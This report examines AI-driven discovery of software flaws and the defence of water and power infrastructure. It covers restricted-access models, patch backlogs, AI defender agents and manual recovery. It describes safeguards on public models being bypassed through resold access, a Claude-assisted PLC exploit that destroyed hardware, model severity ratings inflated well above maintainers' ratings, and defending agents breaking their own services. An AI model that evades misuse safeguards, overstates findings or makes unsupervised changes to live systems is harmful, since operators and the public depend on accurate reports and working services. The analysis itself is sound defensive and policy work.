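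Since then, the head start has depended more on safeguards than on secrecy, because attackers can use the defenders' model if they get past the safeguards on its public version. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, from mythos.one, explains that Claude Fable 5.1, public since September, and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Fable 5.1 declines high-risk security requests or passes them to other Claude models, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes these limits for vetted defenders.

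In November, Anthropic decided that its safeguards were too weak and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen requests for signs of abuse (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei announced at the same time that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The release pause gives vetted defenders time for repairs if they can use a finished model while it lasts. The training delay gives defenders at least six more weeks to fix flaws that current models have found, but no exclusive use of the next model, which does not exist yet.

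OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, with two levels of access. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), Daybreak Blue supports common defensive work with the company's main models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval by September 2026. That month, OpenAI announced Daybreak for America, which gives priority to water and wastewater systems, electricity grids and local governments. It is part of $1 billion in subsidised access that OpenAI wants defenders to use within six months.

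After the July attacks on water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities credits, access and technical help, which they used to review system settings as well as code. Reviewing a plant's settings is useful because a model can find a factory-set password or a programmable logic controller exposed to the internet, and the operator can fix either one without waiting for a patch.

It is too early to say how far Daybreak for America has reached. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that OpenAI has not said how many public-sector and water-system staff its initial pilot trains. The company also mentions utilities that serve more than half the US population, but those are the utilities whose representatives came to a meeting. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) adds that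 many operators still lack workers who understand the physical systems, a shortage that access to a model does not fix.

### The government's channel

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary channel between AI companies and infrastructure operators. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets a developer give the government up to 30 days with a highly capable model before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

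The order gives the 30 days of early access to the government and sets no minimum for operators. A water utility on the list of trusted partners could therefore get the model only shortly before everyone else. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), however, describes the 30 days as early access for both the government and certain operators, and notes that earlier drafts had 90.

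The order also created a clearinghouse, which the White House launched in July as Gold Eagle, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) explains that the clearinghouse cannot direct companies to fix anything. By August it was taking in reports of flaws, checking them and removing duplicates before passing them to CISA's existing system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). This work is necessary when several AI models report the same flaw to the same people. The experts in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) call the government's promises overblown but think the initiative could help organisations decide what to patch first.

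Companies that share information through Gold Eagle also face some legal uncertainty. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that when Gold Eagle started, the law protecting such sharing was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association told S&P Global (2026) that industry and government must be ready to fix flaws as quickly as AI finds them. Gold Eagle may reduce C and perhaps P in the inequality, but it cannot make a utility's next outage come sooner.

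### How the head start ends

No AI company can keep a capability to itself for long. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks the leading American laboratories are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than six months to a year ahead of their Chinese rivals. Several of those Chinese rivals publish open-weight models. Even after a full year's head start, the PLC in the table would still be unpatched in 28 per cent of cases.

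Attackers can also buy access. The NCSC found them using illicitly resold access during the autumn of 2026. The company has to balance admitting more defenders against the risk of leaks, because each organisation it admits is another place where a login can leak. Suppose one approved organisation in 1,000 leaks its access in a year, independently of the others. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one leak that year is 18 per cent, and with 2,000 it is 86 per cent. The company can close a leaked account once it notices the leak, but an attacker needs only a few hours to search a program for flaws.

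Utilities that rely on this arrangement depend on private firms whose plans they cannot check. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, so nobody outside can confirm the delay. The post concedes that the company had mentioned the delay in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the schedule probably did change. Still, the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough and who receives access in the meantime. Amodei does not think voluntary commitments are enough and wants legally enforceable standards for the whole industry, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

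Defenders outside the chosen countries have to wait for access. Glasswing's partners in June were spread over more than 15 countries, which leaves out most of the world. OpenAI starts with the United States and intends to expand to partner countries, and the executive order gives the American government a say in who is trusted. Excluding foreigners would be shortsighted even from a purely American point of view, because three of the four manufacturers that account for half of CISA's water-sector advisories (Siemens, Schneider Electric and ABB) have their headquarters in Europe. A waterworks in Ohio that depends on a German engineer to patch its controller benefits when that engineer gets the model early.

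### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Mythos Preview found a critical flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model also built a working exploit, which would have let an attacker forge the digital certificates that prove a website's identity. The attacker could then have run a convincing copy of a bank's website.

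A flaw reported by a model may not be real, so someone has to confirm it. Under Anthropic's usual procedure, one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* adds that reviewers also check whether a fix already exists. A working exploit makes confirmation easier because a reviewer can run it.

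The report then goes privately to the code's maintainers. By convention, the finder keeps the flaw secret for about 90 days or until a patch is ready. Meanwhile, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a short string computed from its details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can check that they match the hash.

The maintainers of wolfSSL had released a patch by late May, while the technical details were still secret. For the patch to reach a device, the manufacturer has to issue its own update and the owner has to install it. Some owners do not know that their equipment contains the library. Nobody has published how many of the billions of devices that use wolfSSL now run the repaired version.

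Anthropic's list includes at least one flaw closer to industrial control. It is a high-severity memory error in open62541, an open-source library for a protocol that industrial machines use to exchange data. A manufacturer that uses the library would have to go through the same steps before a utility had a fix to install.

### How many findings become fixes

Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) counts the findings in open-source software that have got through each step. These are the totals on 2 November 2026.

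| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Installed by users | Unknown |

Outside firms had reviewed 1,862 of the reports in the fourth row, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for everything at once. Anthropic acknowledges that it has confirmed many more flaws than it has had the capacity to report.

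The security company VulnCheck counts far fewer repairs in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which finds only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger behind the dashboard. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that a further 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. That makes about 4 per cent fixed, compared with 12 per cent on Anthropic's figures.

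Both numbers come from Anthropic's data. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while the 217 are the ledger entries with the status "fixed". The larger number is the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and ended its critique with an advertisement, which may explain some of the sharp tone.

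Both percentages are somewhat unfair to the maintainers because many reports had only just arrived, so it is fairer to look at flaws reported earlier. On 22 May the dashboard showed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched, according to a message on the Openwall mailing list (Openwall, 2026). Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by that date, 61 per cent of those flaws would still have been unpatched in November, more than five months later. Some of the reports were duplicates or concerned flaws that the maintainers chose not to fix, but repair in open-source software is clearly slow.

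Maintainers are also falling further behind. Between May and November, they patched slightly more than three flaws a day and received about 21 reports a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 still waiting, even if no more arrived. The Indian Express reports that serious flaws take an average of two weeks to patch, but that average can include only patched flaws, which at the time were 75 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported.

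Companies that repair their own products do much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches, according to Anthropic, and Business Today reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. These companies have paid engineers, and their private repairs do not appear in VulnCheck's count. PLC makers also have paid engineers, so they may be able to write patches quickly, but their customers will still have to wait for yearly outages to install them.

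The reports themselves cause part of the delay. By November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity. He had yet to judge the other nine. Anthropic's figure of 94 per cent real flaws covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed, so it cannot be applied to such reports. Curl's result may be unusually bad because people had already searched its code very thoroughly. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

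Cornelißen runs a project that also uses AI to search open-source code. It checks each finding and prepares proof before contacting the maintainer, and maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80 per cent of its 120 reports. The project is tiny and Cornelißen is describing his own work, but his results fit curl's experience and suggest that a company with limited staff may get more flaws fixed by sending fewer, better reports.

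### Letting AI write the repair

If people are the bottleneck, AI may be able to do more of the repair work. DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in widely used open-source programs without human help. DARPA had planted most of the flaws. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of those, or 80 per cent. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. The average task cost about $152.

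Models have improved much since then, so these results probably underestimate what automatic repair can do now. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans code and proposes patches, fixed 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes patches that the company's models wrote for major browsers and for the operating systems FreeBSD and Linux. OpenAI has also published the design of a "Defense Factory", in which agents find a flaw, confirm it and prepare a tested fix for people to review.

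Reviewing a patch still takes time, but much less than writing one. Anthropic's 4,458 unpatched reports are spread over at most 680 projects, or about 6.6 each. If every report came with a good patch that a maintainer could check in two hours, the average project would need about 13 hours. Some projects would need far more, since curl alone received 45 reports. The work still looks manageable, provided the patches are good. A machine-written patch can pass every test and still break something the tests do not cover, so a maintainer who accepts bad patches introduces new flaws.

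Automatic repair would help the web service much more than the PLC. If AI wrote the patch in one day instead of 14, the web service would be safe after 32 days. The PLC's patch would be ready on day 91, and the chance of a timely outage would rise only from 4 to 8 per cent. The manufacturer's 60 days of building and testing matter more. If AI helped to cut those to 10 days as well, the chance would reach 22 per cent. Manufacturers will be careful about shortening this work, because a bad update to a pump controller can cut off the water just as an attack can.

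### Choosing what to fix

Nobody can fix everything that AI now finds. VulnCheck counted 93,450 entries published in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities in 2026 up to 9 November. The year's total passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, a share that has changed little.

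Attackers exploit a steady share of recorded flaws, but the total is growing rapidly, so defenders face more exploited flaws. The share amounts to about 1,400 of the first 100,000 flaws of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Because the percentage is low, an individual utility can benefit greatly from choosing carefully which flaws to fix. If its equipment contains 200 of the recorded flaws, attackers will exploit about three of them at the average rate. If its staff have time to fix only 20 and pick them at random, they will most likely miss all three.

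Operators should first fix the flaws that attackers are already using, which CISA lists. They should then fix flaws in equipment that outsiders can reach, starting with those that could have the worst physical consequences. For example, an operator can leave a serious flaw in a reporting computer on an isolated network until the next outage, but should fix a less serious one sooner if it is in the system that gives vendors remote access to the dosing pumps.

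Severity ratings are a poor substitute for this kind of judgement, particularly when a model assigns them. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). A utility with three employees cannot work out where to begin from a list on which nine items out of ten are urgent. Ratings from a model or a maintainer also leave out facts that the utility's own engineers know, such as which pump serves the hospital.

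The 1.4 per cent figure also has limits as a forecast. It reflects attackers' choices when writing an exploit took skill and time, and AI is reducing the need for both. It covers only detected exploitation, and it mostly describes criminals, who can choose any profitable victim. A small group that wants to shut down one city's water has no reason to prefer the same flaws, so a utility should not treat an unexploited flaw in a vital controller as harmless.

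### Does faster discovery favour attackers?

People who welcome the large number of findings argue that a program contains a limited number of flaws, and that each repair removes one for every user who installs the update. Mozilla has argued that AI could eventually put an end to zero-days, flaws for which no fix exists when attackers start to use them. Others argue that AI finds flaws much faster than people repair them. In a June blog post criticising Glasswing, the company SecurityPal (2026) argued that a system is most exposed between the discovery of a flaw and its repair, and that the project was creating thousands of such periods.

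SecurityPal's argument is partly mistaken. The flaw was in the program before anyone found it, and a private discovery by itself gives attackers nothing. The danger rises if somebody steals or leaks the findings, or when a patch shows attackers where to look. One AI company, its reviewers and several hundred software projects, some run by volunteers, now hold records of thousands of unpatched flaws. An intruder who stole even part of these records would not have to find those flaws.

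The optimists also have a problem, which is that repairing some of the flaws may hardly slow an attacker down. Suppose an attacker finds k flaws at random in the software a utility uses, and the utility has already installed fixes for a share f of all the flaws there. The chance that at least one of the attacker's finds still works is

1 − fᵏ

If a utility has fixed 90 per cent of its flaws, an attacker who finds ten has a 65 per cent chance that at least one is still unfixed. If it has fixed 99 per cent, the chance is 10 per cent. If it has fixed only 12 per cent, which is Anthropic's figure, the attacker is practically certain to succeed. Most of the benefit therefore comes from fixing the last flaws, and maintainers of open-source software are still far from that point.

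The formula is too pessimistic if attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, as they might when they use similar models. Defenders would then be fixing the flaws that attackers would have found first. Some evidence suggests that searches overlap. By September, Garrity had identified 18 findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, compared with 202 then marked as fixed. In one case that VulnCheck describes, the security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

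VulnCheck also takes a rise in duplicate reports, from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, as evidence that other people are finding the same flaws. This evidence is much weaker because, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, many of the reports duplicated the company's own other findings, so they reveal little about what an attacker would find.

Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the discoveries matter less than Anthropic claimed. The low count could equally mean that the flaws were repaired in time, or that attackers have not yet tried to exploit them.

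There is also disagreement about whether defenders ever had a real lead. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the common view that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers already had comparable tools, and restricting Mythos gave defenders little extra time. But defenders probably did have a real, though short, lead. Mozilla's tenfold increase is hard to explain without some improvement over earlier models, and Mythos was the first model to complete both of the attack simulations that AISI used at the time.

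Finding flaws faster should, on balance, favour defenders wherever a company repairs its own software and sends the update to every user within days, as browser makers and cloud services do. For programmable logic controllers (PLCs), it may well favour attackers, at least in the months between a patch's public release and the next maintenance outage. Manufacturers can reduce that danger by releasing patches shortly before their customers' usual maintenance season. They can also warn utilities beforehand to disconnect the affected controllers, without revealing the flaw.

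## Detecting an attack, working through it and recovering

If a controller's next patch is months away, an intruder may break in before it is installed. The controller's owner then has to detect the intruder, limit what they can do, keep the service running and rebuild whatever they damaged. The early steps have to happen within minutes, while rebuilding can take weeks.

### How many minutes there are

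In 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine they entered to another, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026). ReliaQuest, a rival security company, measured an average of 34 minutes and a minimum of four among its own customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026). Both companies sell faster detection, and their figures mostly describe office networks, where an intruder would need more time to reach equipment such as a pump. But the 16-minute run in Booz Allen's laboratory reached the control zone, so a utility should plan for 16 minutes or less.

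The utility can keep the intruder away from its controllers if

alarm + diagnosis + decision + disconnection < time the intruder needs to reach them

The minutes in this table are illustrative.

| Step | On-call worker at home | Operator on duty who may disconnect | Automatic disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnosis | 30 | 10 | 0 (done afterwards) |
| Decision | 20 | 1 | 0 (made in advance) |
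| Disconnection | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 80 | 15 | 2 |

In a 16-minute attack, the operator on duty would respond with a minute to spare, but the on-call worker would be more than an hour late. A site that is unstaffed at night therefore needs an automatic alarm and automatic disconnection. Diagnosis can wait until the link is down. The staged disconnection plan should already include the decision to disconnect. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Critical Infrastructure Resilience and Escalated Threat Navigation initiative* likewise advises organisations to decide in advance what triggers action and who can authorise it.

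However, an attack may not set off an alarm. US agencies warned in July 2026 that attackers had altered the data on operators' screens and disabled alarm and shutdown logic, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). A utility needs at least one alarm that does not pass through the controller it monitors. For a water main, a separate pressure gauge with its own phone link would be enough. DARPA has funded a more elaborate version, a sensor that uses the faint radio signals a controller gives off to detect from a distance when it is running unfamiliar software.

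### What a plant can safely do by itself

False alarms limit how much of its response a water utility can automate. Suppose a detector checks the network every 30 seconds and wrongly reports an intruder once in 10,000 checks. It makes 1,051,200 checks a year, so it will raise about 105 false alarms. If the utility faces one real attack a year, fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms will be real. Cutting the vendor's access for an hour after each false alarm would lose the utility 105 hours of remote support a year but wouldn't interrupt the water supply. Restarting a controller and stopping a pump for ten minutes each time would leave the pump idle for 17.5 hours a year.

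| Response to suspicious traffic | Cost of a false alarm | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the vendor's remote access | A repair has to wait | Yes |
| Cut the link to the office network | Managers lose current figures | Yes, if the plant has passed an isolation test |
| Refuse changes to controllers' programs | An engineer has to visit the site | Yes |
| Restart the operator's computer | The operator cannot see the plant for several minutes | Only if another screen is working |
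| Restart a PLC | A pump or valve may stop | No |

Machinery should stop automatically only when an instrument detects a physical danger. For example, a float switch can cut a pump's power when the tank is too full. Odd network traffic should not trigger a shutdown, because an attacker could then stop the plant just by sending some.

Researchers at Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology have tried to automate more than this. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026), they observe that existing guidance leaves the response to an intrusion largely to human operators. They attacked a replica of a small industrial network repeatedly over 14 days and used the traffic to train a software agent. Every 30 seconds the agent receives six counts of network traffic and estimates how far an intruder has got. It then either waits or resets one supervisory computer, one of two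 water-tank processes, or every computer in the supervisory and control networks. The best version did almost as well as one given the full state of the network, according to Help Net Security's *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (2026).

The test conditions favoured the agent. It worked from a description of how its attacker behaves, which a real utility would not have, and the replica had only three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two tanks. A reset can briefly interrupt operations, and the researchers left operational safety for later work. But a utility could use the agent's running estimate without letting it reset anything. A screen showing an 80 per cent chance that someone had taken over the engineering workstation would speed up diagnosis, and a wrong estimate would waste some of an operator's time.

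An agent that can rewrite a controller's program is more dangerous. The security company Forescout had Claude help adapt an attack from one model of WAGO controller to another, and the process accidentally destroyed hardware, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026). Forescout was testing an attack, and people gave Claude a lot of guidance, but a defender's agent that experimented on a live controller could also ruin it.

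### AI agents as defenders

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known direct comparison of AI attackers and defenders, reported in *Cybersecurity AI*. It consisted of 23 matches on the training site Hack The Box. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical, vulnerable Linux machines. One agent on each team defended its own machine while another tried to break into the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The defenders had the administrator password for their machine, while the attackers had only a network address.

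Attackers got into the opposing machine in 13 of 46 attempts, or 28.3 per cent. The defenders' success rate depends on what counts as success.

| What the defender had to do | Successes out of 46 | Rate | p-value for the difference from attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.02 |
| Patch a flaw and keep every service running | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| Do both, with no intrusion at all | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

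A defender that fixed one flaw and missed several others still counted as successful, so the 54.3 per cent is not the share of flaws that the agents patched. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if attackers and defenders were equally likely to succeed. By convention, researchers call a gap significant if that chance is below 5 per cent, so only the gap based on the 54.3 per cent figure is significant.

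The defenders lost their lead mainly by breaking their own services. They often changed settings that had nothing to do with the flaw, such as those for remote login. In one match both defenders patched a flaw and neither attacker got in, but the teams scored only 0 and 50 out of 200 for keeping their services available. In eight of the eleven matches that had a winner, neither team had captured anything, so availability alone decided the result.

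Balassone and colleagues interpret the stricter results as near-parity between attack and defence, but 46 attempts are too few to show that. When defenders must keep services running, the results are compatible with anything from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software. Mayoral-Vilches later wrote, in a paper on the Cyber Resilience Act, that defenders "out-patch attackers" in such contests, which is true only by the loosest measure.

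A water utility defends its computers to keep the water running, so it has to use a strict measure. On this evidence, it should not let an agent repair a live control system unsupervised. The evidence is also old. Models have improved greatly at both attack and defence since 2025, and the contest cannot show which has improved more. Newer comparisons are scarce partly because defence is harder to score. *CWE-bench* (2026) explains that a working exploit is enough to prove an attack succeeded, but someone has to check that a repair has removed the flaw. Someone also has to check that everything else still works.

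The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term for a similar reason. AI can let an attacker find a flaw and write an exploit in fewer steps and less time. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and change systems that other people depend on, and AI cannot shorten this work as easily.

The consultation describes continuous defence as a longer-term hope. Most organisations now check their security from time to time, for example with an annual test. AI would instead look for flaws, patch them, verify software, watch for intruders and respond to them all the time, using one shared, up-to-date picture of the network. If it found an exposed PLC in the morning, it could watch that PLC more closely until the afternoon's repair. Defenders could gain a lasting advantage because they can see all of their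 own network, while an intruder has to explore it. Paul England, one of the authors, calls the longer-term outlook "cautiously optimistic" in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026).

That advantage requires defenders to know their own networks, and many small utilities do not, as Juneau found. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that hopes for AI defence are more realistic for well-equipped companies than for "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software and have too few security staff. A shared service could help these organisations. LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days* reports that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is planning a national system in which AI agents would flag threats to critical infrastructure. It should be running within five years, which is a long time given how fast AI is advancing.

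### Weeks without vendors or the internet

CISA launched its own version of CI Fortify in May 2026. It tells operators to assume that in a conflict the telephone network, the internet and their vendors will be unreliable, and that attackers will already have some access to their control networks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that operators should prepare to run safely in isolation "for weeks to months". Because isolation may fail or come too late, CISA also asks them to prepare for recovery by documenting how their systems work, backing up important files, and practising both replacing equipment and running without it.

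The backups have to be offline, or the intruder may erase them. They also have to predate the intrusion, which may have begun years earlier. Hammer, in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, recalls a 2024 warning from CISA and the FBI that Chinese state hackers had been inside American infrastructure networks for at least five years. If a utility keeps only the last twelve monthly copies, all of them may contain the intruder's changes. A pump controller's program seldom changes, so the utility can keep the version from the day the plant opened, with a signed record of each change since.

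The Australian Signals Directorate wants operators to be able to rebuild their vital systems completely, and to test their copies of firmware (the software built into a device) as well as its settings. For a single PLC that runs a pump, a rebuild might go like this:

1. A worker switches the pump to hand control, so the water keeps flowing.
2. An engineer takes a spare PLC from the store and loads the firmware and program from the offline copy, using a laptop that has never been on the network.
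3. The engineer compares the set points with a printed list and gives the PLC new passwords.
4. On the bench, the engineer feeds the PLC false tank levels and checks that it starts and stops at the right ones.
5. A worker connects it to the pump and watches the tank fill and empty once.
6. The PLC rejoins the control network only after staff have rebuilt or checked the other machines there, since an infected workstation could reprogram it within minutes.

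If these steps take six hours per PLC and two engineers can each rebuild two PLCs a day, a utility with 40 PLCs needs ten days to rebuild them all. If eight of them are enough to supply the town at a basic level, the engineers can restore that supply in two days by rebuilding those eight first. Knowing which eight they are therefore helps more than having a third engineer, who would only shorten the full rebuild to about seven days.

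Spares are harder to arrange. The Canadian guidance asks operators to identify parts that take a long time to arrive or that only one supplier makes. Suppose five neighbouring utilities each need eight spare PLCs. They could share a store of ten instead of buying 40, which is sensible if fires or floods hit one utility at a time. But if one flaw lets an attacker ruin PLCs at all five, each utility gets only two of the eight it needs. The utilities can share spares for accidents, but each should own enough to keep supplying its most important customers.

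CISA has begun assessing some operators' ability to do all this. Its regional offices will do much of the work, but they have lost many staff to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations. The agency has approval to hire 329 people for critical vacancies. Nick Andersen, its acting director, notes that an electricity company can choose which customers to supply first, while water systems are not designed for this. A water utility may have to restore pressure to a whole district before a hospital there gets any.

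### Recovery by hand, in 2015 and now

In December 2015, attackers cut off power to more than 230,000 people served by three electricity distribution companies in western Ukraine. The companies sent workers to the substations to operate the switches by hand and restored power within hours. The control centres did not work fully for another two months, according to NSA's *Exercise a System Recovery Plan* (2019). The recovery depended on switches that a person could operate and on workers who were close enough to reach them and knew how to use them.

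In July 2026, attackers changed passwords and network addresses at American water utilities so that operators could no longer reach their own controllers, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026). Most of the affected utilities kept running under manual control, as WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports. In Minnesota, Plymouth lost communications with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations but kept them going. Maple Plain declared a local emergency to support its response and also kept its services running. Braham's treatment plant shut down, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible until the plant restarted a few hours later.

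This is good evidence that small utilities can still work by hand for a few hours or days, but not that they could do so for months. Hammer says that remote connections let two people run a plant that used to need six, and a utility cannot hire the other four in an emergency.

A utility with twelve unstaffed sites might have to send a worker to each one every four hours. If a visit takes half an hour including the drive, the visits take 36 hours of work a day, which requires 6.3 people working 40 hours a week. A staff of three could do it by working twelve hours a day with no days off, which is possible for a week but not for three months. If float switches could run six of the sites with only one visit a day to each, the work would fall to 21 hours a day, or 3.7 people, and the staff of three would need only one borrowed worker.

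An operator with fewer staff could probably repeat the first few hours of Ukraine's recovery, provided the equipment still has hand controls, but repeating the two months that followed would be much harder. Simple automatic devices at each site make that longer period easier to manage, while automation that depends on a central computer makes it harder, because it lets a utility reduce its staff and then fails at every site at once.

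### Restarting a dead grid

The Ukrainian companies had a great advantage because the rest of the national grid still had power. If a whole region loses power, closing the switches does not restore it. Most large power stations also need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can start. An engineer quoted in *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) says that any generator larger than about 30 or 40 megawatts needs a smaller one to start it.

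Restarting from nothing is called a black start, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Operators disconnect most customers, so that the first generator does not have to supply everyone at once.
2. They start a small diesel, gas or hydroelectric generator that needs no outside power.
3. They send its electricity along a chosen line to a larger power station. This line is called the cranking path.
4. The larger station starts, and operators reconnect customers in small groups.
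5. Other areas do the same, and operators join two areas once their currents alternate in step.

The fourth step is delicate because supply has to match demand at every moment. After a long outage, the refrigerators and heaters in a neighbourhood all switch on at once, so an area that normally uses 5 megawatts may briefly draw 10. If the generators cannot keep up, protective relays disconnect them and the operators have to start again.

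An attacker can make recovery harder. Walter Weiss, who ran DARPA's research on the problem, explains in DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) that falsified data could show power at a substation that has none, so nobody would think to restore it. If the control software is lost, engineers may spend weeks manually building a model of tens of thousands of points on the grid. A prototype from Carnegie Mellon University can build the model in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop.

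DARPA tested its tools in seven exercises on Plum Island, a government-owned island off Long Island, New York. The programme aimed to restore electricity within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*. In November 2018, participants from real utilities ran two fictional companies on live 13,200-volt lines. In the scenario, the grid had been down for a month, long enough to drain the backup batteries at power stations and substations. One company had to keep a derelict laboratory supplied no matter what, and a row of inflatable dancing figures showed whether the laboratory still had power.

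That company first restored power to the building by hand, assuming its computers were giving false information. The organisers kept attacking, and planned to release a program that erased data and could have forced the teams to start over. When one utility failed, the only way to restore power to the building was to route it from the other, substation by substation (Defense One, 2018).

By the last exercise, held over five days in October 2020, there were three fictional utilities. Staff from real utilities and the National Guard operated the tools, which the researchers had previously operated themselves. This was progress, because the tools would not help in a blackout if only their inventors could use them. DARPA reports that the tools detected threats on the test grid but gives no time for restoring power, so its account does not show whether the teams would have met the seven-day goal.

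Exercises like these can also expose bad assumptions. Tim Yardley, who led the work on the test grid, found that some tools relied on conditions unlikely to hold in a real emergency, according to the University of Illinois' *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration*. But three miniature utilities on an island are much simpler than a region with millions of customers. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* points out that nobody has ever had to restart several utilities after a cyberattack without power, phones or the internet, so any estimate of how long it would take is still a guess.

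### Testing whether a utility is ready

The British power plant that attackers shut down in July 2026 came back after four days. James Griffiths, a former adviser to GCHQ, thinks this could count as quick, depending on the scale of the attack, as Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports. Outsiders cannot tell, because they do not know how long the owner had planned for. A utility that sets its targets beforehand can measure itself against them. For the fictional town of 40,000 with one hospital, the targets might be these:

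| What to measure | How to test it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to disconnect | Trigger a harmless alarm at 3 a.m. without warning | 5 minutes |
| Time to supply the hospital by hand | Switch off the control network in the hospital's district, with the tank full and staff standing by | 2 hours |
| Time to restore service with no outside help | Rebuild from spares and offline copies, without vendors or the internet | Half of normal flow in 8 hours, and every customer in 24 |
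| Backups that work | Load programs chosen at random onto a spare PLC | All of them |
| Endurance | Compare staff hours, fuel and chemicals with the daily need under hand control | 90 days |

No single number is enough to measure recovery. Suppose one utility restores half its service, including the hospital, after two hours and the rest after 48. Another restores everything at once after 24 hours. The first loses the equivalent of 25 hours of full service and the second loses 24, so the second looks slightly better by that measure, even though its hospital would have had to evacuate. The time taken to restore service to critical customers therefore needs its own target.

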